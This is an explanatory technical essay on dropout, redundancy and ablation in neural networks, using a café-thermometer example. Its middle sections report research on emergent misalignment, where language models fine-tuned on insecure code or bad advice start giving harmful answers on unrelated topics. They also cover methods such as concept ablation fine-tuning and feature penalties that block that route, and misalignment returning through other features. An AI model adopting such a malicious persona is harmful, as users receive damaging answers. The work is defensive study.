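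Even after this training, removing consecutive layers harmed the model, especially when they made up its first or last half. Of the individual layers, the first and last mattered most. The middle layers are poor substitutes for them, because the early layers process the raw input and the late ones prepare the choice of word. Fan and colleagues also found that a higher drop rate in training helped when they planned to remove many layers, and they recommend a rate of 0.5 for very small models.

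The dropout rate can also vary by layer. *LayerSkip* (2024) trains models that can stop early and predict the next word from an intermediate layer. Its dropout rate rises from zero in the first layer to a maximum in the last, and the training loss also rewards good predictions from earlier layers. This schedule prepares the model to lose its last layers, whereas LayerDrop's uniform rate suits the removal of layers throughout. The damage from ablating a layer therefore depends partly on the dropout schedule used in training. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) revisits layer dropping as a way to make large language models cheaper to train and run.

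### Language models without dropout

Dropout of individual units has become less common in language models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which date from 2018 to 2020, all used a rate of 0.1. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that developers of large language models no longer use it in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Dropout was mainly used to prevent overfitting. A model that reads each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, so dropout has drawbacks and little benefit. Practice may have changed since 2025, and a later model's training report is the place to check.

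The researchers tested this reasoning by training BERT and two sizes of Pythia, an openly documented language model, with and without dropout. The larger Pythia had 1.4 billion parameters. Without dropout, the models predicted held-out text better, the Pythia models were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions after further training. Using dropout for only the first 35% of pretraining was also worse than not using it at all.

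Liu, Bauer and Manning also looked for signs of redundancy by trying to change facts stored in BERT. One editing method, MEND, converts the gradient for a new fact into a small change to the weights. After enough pretraining, it succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. A second method, ReFT, changes activations instead, and worked equally well with and without dropout. They suggest that dropout produces several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit to one leaves others in place. They did not locate any copies, and the ReFT result does not support the idea. It could be tested directly by ablating the same components in pairs of models like theirs, which differ only in dropout, and comparing the damage.

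Much of the evidence about backup heads comes from GPT-2-small, which, like other models of its generation, was trained with dropout. Newer models may therefore have less redundancy of that kind. But a model pretrained without dropout may still be fine-tuned with it. Liu, Bauer and Manning turned dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT for specific tasks, because fine-tuning went through the data more than once.

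### The duplicate-neuron objection

*FD-Loss* (2026) argues that random dropout does nothing to separate neurons that have become identical. Suppose two hidden neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights. When dropout removes either one, training adjusts the other to reduce the resulting error. Over many examples, both receive the same average adjustment, so nothing pushes them towards different features. Individual steps may make them differ slightly, but only by chance.

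This is unsurprising because a duplicate raises a feature's chance of survival from 1 − λ to 1 − λ², which helps during dropout training. The duplicate is wasteful only if the network needs that neuron for something else and will never lose units after training.

The proposed alternative rescales the hidden activations so that every correlation between them lies between −1 and 1, then adds a penalty on correlations between different activations. In tests on 20 datasets of tables, images and text, it beat dropout 65% of the time. The largest gain in accuracy was 5.35 percentage points, on tabular data with correlated features. These results support using the method to improve accuracy, but they don't show how the networks cope with missing units. A penalty that removes duplication among units should make each one harder to replace, so engineers who expect units to fail may prefer to keep the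 duplication.

### What an interpreter should do differently

Ablating single units becomes more misleading as the number of copies grows, as with the café's even split between two thermometers. If m units contribute equally to a prediction, and the loss is the squared distance from the intact prediction, removing one unit increases the loss by only 1/m² as much as removing them all, which is a quarter for two units and a sixteenth for four.

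A researcher should therefore find out which layers had dropout during training, and at what rate, before interpreting small effects. Units whose activations rise and fall together across many inputs are candidates for joint ablation. If these units are in one layer, the researcher can also ablate the direction they share, which removes the common signal from all of them. The researcher should test neighbouring layers in the same way, since AlexNet's dependence on single units grew in the layer before the one with dropout. When removing random units, the researcher should continue well past the dropout rate used in training, because a network may become fragile only beyond that rate.

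McGrath and colleagues found that dropout is not the only source of self-repair. Training a model without dropout therefore removes one reason to expect copies, but joint ablation is still necessary.

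## Removing a chosen feature during training

Dropout removes units at random, whatever they represent. An engineer who already knows which feature a model should not rely on can instead remove that feature from every training example. This prevents the model from learning to use the feature, whereas removing it from only some examples would not, because the feature would still be useful when present.

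### Removing a feature sometimes or always

Suppose the café plans to move thermometer A into the kitchen, where its readings will depend on the ovens rather than the weather. Thermometer B will stay by the door. The café wants to train a new rule before the move, using old records in which sales follow A exactly and the two thermometers' readings have a correlation of 0.9.

Random input ablation removes both thermometers at the same rate. If training instead replaces only A with its average, with probability λ, the best weights for any λ below 1 are

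weight on A = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.81λ)

weight on B = 0.9λ / (0.19 + 0.81λ)

The table gives the average squared errors after training. In the last column, A works but its readings have nothing to do with sales.

| How often training removes A | Weights on A and B | A at the counter | A removed | A in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| In 10% of examples | 0.701 and 0.332 | 0.021 | 0.513 | 1.004 |
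| In half of examples | 0.319 and 0.756 | 0.109 | 0.211 | 0.313 |
| Always, from a starting weight of 0 on A | 0 and 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always, from a starting weight of 1 on A | 1 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.19 |

When A is removed from some training examples, the model learns to predict from B as well but still uses A. Even as λ approaches 1, A's weight falls only to 0.19, because A still improves the prediction in the few examples where it is present.

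When training always removes A, A's weight has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and training never changes it. A new rule that starts with zero weight on A keeps it at zero, and restoring A makes no difference wherever it hangs. But if the café starts from its old rule, A keeps its weight of 1 while B gains a weight of 0.9. Restoring A then makes the rule count the same heat twice, and after the move the rule also responds to the ovens.

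Constant removal therefore stops a model from learning to rely on a feature but doesn't undo existing reliance. This matters for language models because engineers usually apply the method after pretraining.

### Projecting out a direction

Thermometer A has its own column in the data. A language model usually represents a property as a direction across many activations, so setting one neuron to zero would remove only part of it. Let h be the list of activations at some point in the network and r a direction of length 1. Projection replaces h with

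h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, measures how far h extends along r. If h is (5, 5) and r is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 7. Subtracting 7r from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is zero. The subtraction doesn't change the part of h at right angles to r. To remove several directions, the researcher first finds perpendicular directions that span the same space, then subtracts the component along each.

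Projection is a zero ablation of one direction, r. During training, it also removes the component along r from the gradient that passes back through the projection. Later layers can't learn to use the value along r at that point, and earlier layers get no gradient through the projection to change that value. Layers after the projection can still write along r, so one projection doesn't keep the direction empty throughout the network.

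### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model can fit such data by learning only to write flawed code, or by learning to answer in general as a malicious character would.

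Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to block the broad route. They look for candidate directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, or with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Bereska and colleagues used to count features. A person interprets the candidates and picks out the unwanted ones. CAFT projects these out of the activations during fine-tuning, but not when the finished model is used.

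*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using directions from principal component analysis, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that CAFT was tested only on these two models, and that someone has to interpret the features again for each new model.

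Drake and Eberstadt tried a version that skips this search. They subtracted the average activations on acceptable answers from the average on misaligned ones and used the difference as a single "persona" direction. They projected this direction out of the later layers while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.75% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1.6% when they projected out the persona direction and 4.4% when they projected out a random one. The drop in misalignment was therefore specific to the persona direction, though each condition had only one training run. The model trained with the persona direction projected out wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, slightly less than the 10.4% for the random direction.

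Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, obtained a larger effect, but with a greater drawback. He ran a 14-billion-parameter model on the same answers twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once as careful. Before any fine-tuning, he derived four directions from the differences in activations. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in one domain. Removing the four directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers to other questions from 27.7% to zero, while removing four random directions left it at 27.5%.

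But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so the projection seems to have blocked the narrow behaviour along with the broad one. Nadaf cautions that both scores use the same alignment ratings, so the second result isn't independent of the first. The projection didn't stop the model from learning in general, since fine-tuning on harmless data still worked fully with it in place. Bad advice may be hard to represent without the directions for a reckless speaker.

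Projecting the same directions out of the model after fine-tuning, rather than during it, removed only 36% of its misalignment. The model may have had other ways to produce the behaviour by then, although Nadaf could not rule out that the later operation was weaker.

### When removal backfires or goes too far

Subtracting a fixed amount along a direction r during training can make the model produce a larger value along r. Suppose a task needs a value of 2, and the experimenter subtracts 4 every time. Training can compensate by making earlier layers produce 6. When the subtraction stops, later layers receive 6 instead of the 2 the task needs. Training can't compensate this way if the experimenter projects r out, because projection removes whatever value the earlier layers produce along r.

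Drake and Eberstadt observed this kind of reversal when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Subtracting the persona direction from activations during training raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Pushing activations along random directions gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%. They conclude that removing a direction can be counterproductive when the training data are openly harmful. Their results support this for subtraction, but they didn't test projection, and Nadaf found no such reversal when he used projection in training on bad advice.

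Another objection is that projection removes too much. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the pretrained model may need the direction for legitimate parts of the task. It proposes leaving the activations unchanged and constraining the weight updates so that fine-tuning cannot add new reliance on the direction. This would suit the café if A were useful for some other prediction. However, when Nadaf tried a related constraint, projecting the directions out of the weight gradient, misalignment was 26.6%, against 26.7% without it. The two constraints are not identical, so this result does not refute the proposal, but it is a reason to test it carefully.

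### A second route to the same behaviour

In the café, the second route is the one the engineer wants. In a language model, training can also find a second route to the unwanted behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, show this with a method that penalises features instead of projecting them out. They compared a model before and after it became misaligned, and selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause the misalignment and reverse it. Their training loss was

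fine-tuning loss + strength × squared movement of the chosen features in the harmful direction

where they measured the movement from the original model's activations. The penalty is zero if a feature stays where it was or moves the other way, so the model can still use the feature at its original level.

Across six kinds of bad advice and flawed code, one setting of the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Unlike Nadaf's projection, the penalty removed most of the broad misalignment while keeping most of the narrow behaviour.

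These models had been trained on their data only once. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the penalised one, to stop them learning to bypass it, didn't prevent the return. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's at each step of text generation eliminated the misalignment. A new search found other features in that layer that could influence the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The evidence suggests that misalignment returned through features in the same layer that the original penalty didn't cover.

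A short training run can make any method that removes a feature during training look more effective than it is. The researcher should keep training after the model has learned the narrow task, then search the finished model again for directions that carry the unwanted behaviour.

### Removing a feature part of the time to teach others

A feature can also be useful but so easy to learn that it keeps the network from learning others. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2023) studied this in contrastive learning, where a network learns without labels. The network receives two altered copies of each image and learns to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other images. If each image has a large digit on it, the network can match many copies by the digit alone and learn little about the object behind it.

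The experimenters overlaid digits, letters or shapes on small photographs from ten classes. After the contrastive training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's representations and measured how accurately it identified the objects. With standard alterations, accuracy was 86.2% for networks trained on plain photographs and 58.8% for those trained on photographs with digits.

They then destroyed the overlay in a share of the training images. Object recognition improved in all three image collections, and a similar test with spoken digits over background noise gave the same pattern. At some rates of removal, the network still learned the overlay well. Similarly, when training removes A from half the examples in the café's case, B gains weight and A keeps some of its own.

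Tamkin and colleagues also used a second network, called a viewmaker, that learns which alterations make the matching task hardest. It often obscured the overlaid digits, though nobody instructed it to. Object accuracy on the photographs with digits rose to 69.3%, and accuracy on the digits themselves rose from 86.7% to 94.3%. The viewmaker did slightly worse than the standard alterations on plain photographs, so a general advantage doesn't explain these gains. With letters as the overlay, however, object accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.9%.

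Chhabra, Thakral and colleagues (2025), in *DIVINE*, apply a similar idea to ordinary image classifiers. Their method uses maps of the features that dominate a model's decisions, suppresses those features, and repeats the process so that the model learns to use less conspicuous ones. They measured the flip rate, which reflects how often small disturbances to an image change the prediction:

| Image collection | Standard training | DIVINE |
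|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-P | 6.53% | 5.36% |
| CIFAR-100-P | 11.75% | 3.10% |
| TinyImageNet-P | 31.90% | 21.85% |

The predictions became more stable in each case, but by very different amounts. A lower flip rate is consistent with the model using more features, but testing this directly would require removing the dominant feature from new images and measuring the model's accuracy.

Engineers can also use repeated removal to build redundancy into a safety behaviour. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained a model while removing the internal directions that already carried such a behaviour. They report that the model rebuilt the behaviour along other directions, which made it harder to disable.

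### Concentrating a capability so that ablation can remove it

Redundancy makes a capability harder to delete from a finished model, because any remaining copy keeps it working. An engineer who plans to delete a capability would prefer it to be stored entirely in a known set of parameters, with nothing else able to replace it.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) make it possible to remove a chosen feature by controlling which parts of the network learn from which examples. They add extra neurons to some layers, then train the model while masking the gradients from examples of the unwanted topic, so that these examples change mainly or only the extra neurons. The masking restricts only learning, so all the neurons still take part in each prediction during this training. Afterwards, they delete the extra neurons.

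The obvious alternative is to leave the unwanted examples out of the training data. That works well if the engineer can identify them all. Routing has an advantage when some are unlabelled, which a small linear model can illustrate. Suppose a signal reaches the output through two weights, p in the part to be kept and q in the part to be deleted. Both start at zero, and the model has learned the task when p + q = 1. A labelled example changes only q, while an unlabelled one changes both weights equally. If a share f of the examples has labels, p grows at 1 − f times the rate of q, so training ends with

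p = (1 − f) / (2 − f)

With labels on half the examples, p is one third, and deleting q removes two thirds of the signal. If the engineer filtered out the labelled half instead, training on the other half would eventually raise p to 1. Routing keeps p lower because q already accounts for much of the signal in the unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for p to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

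They tested it on a small language model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed more of the ability to predict them than filtering did, but somewhat worsened performance on other stories. When every story was labelled, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. A rival design, which used only one of two modules for each story, failed unless all the unwanted stories had labels. Absorption would explain this, because the module to be deleted wasn't used to predict the unlabelled stories and so couldn't reduce the error on them.

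Removal was much less clean in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons initially did more damage outside the target topic, raising the loss by 1.939 on general text and 1.687 on biology texts. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it on two biology examples to see how easily the knowledge returned. The loss remained 0.182 higher on biology and 0.032 higher on general text. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token was about 17% lower on biology and 3% lower on general text. The knowledge was partly localised, but the model still had much of it.

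### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter in a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted topic and treat each training example according to its label:

| Training example | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters that training changes |
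|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Active | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as other material | Set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |

The training described in the second row prepares the model for the final deletion. The same parameters are always missing, unlike in dropout, and the rest of the network learns to handle other material without them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For a given loss on other topics, it had a higher loss on biology than models trained on filtered data. Training needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. They then fine-tuned each model on biology text and counted the tokens it needed to match a model that had never had anything removed:

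| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts the knowledge after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

By this measure, removal was about as complete as if the model had never trained on the articles. The model could still retain some biology learned from articles on other subjects. In a separate test on stories in English and Spanish, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the kept parameters as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the trend is only weak evidence about large ones.

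More recent work has moved to larger models by routing only what they learn after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and 32 billion for ordinary fine-tuning. It freezes the pretrained model and routes new learning into adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Deleting an adapter can undo what the model learned after pretraining, but any capability the frozen model already had remains, as the café's old weight on thermometer A did.
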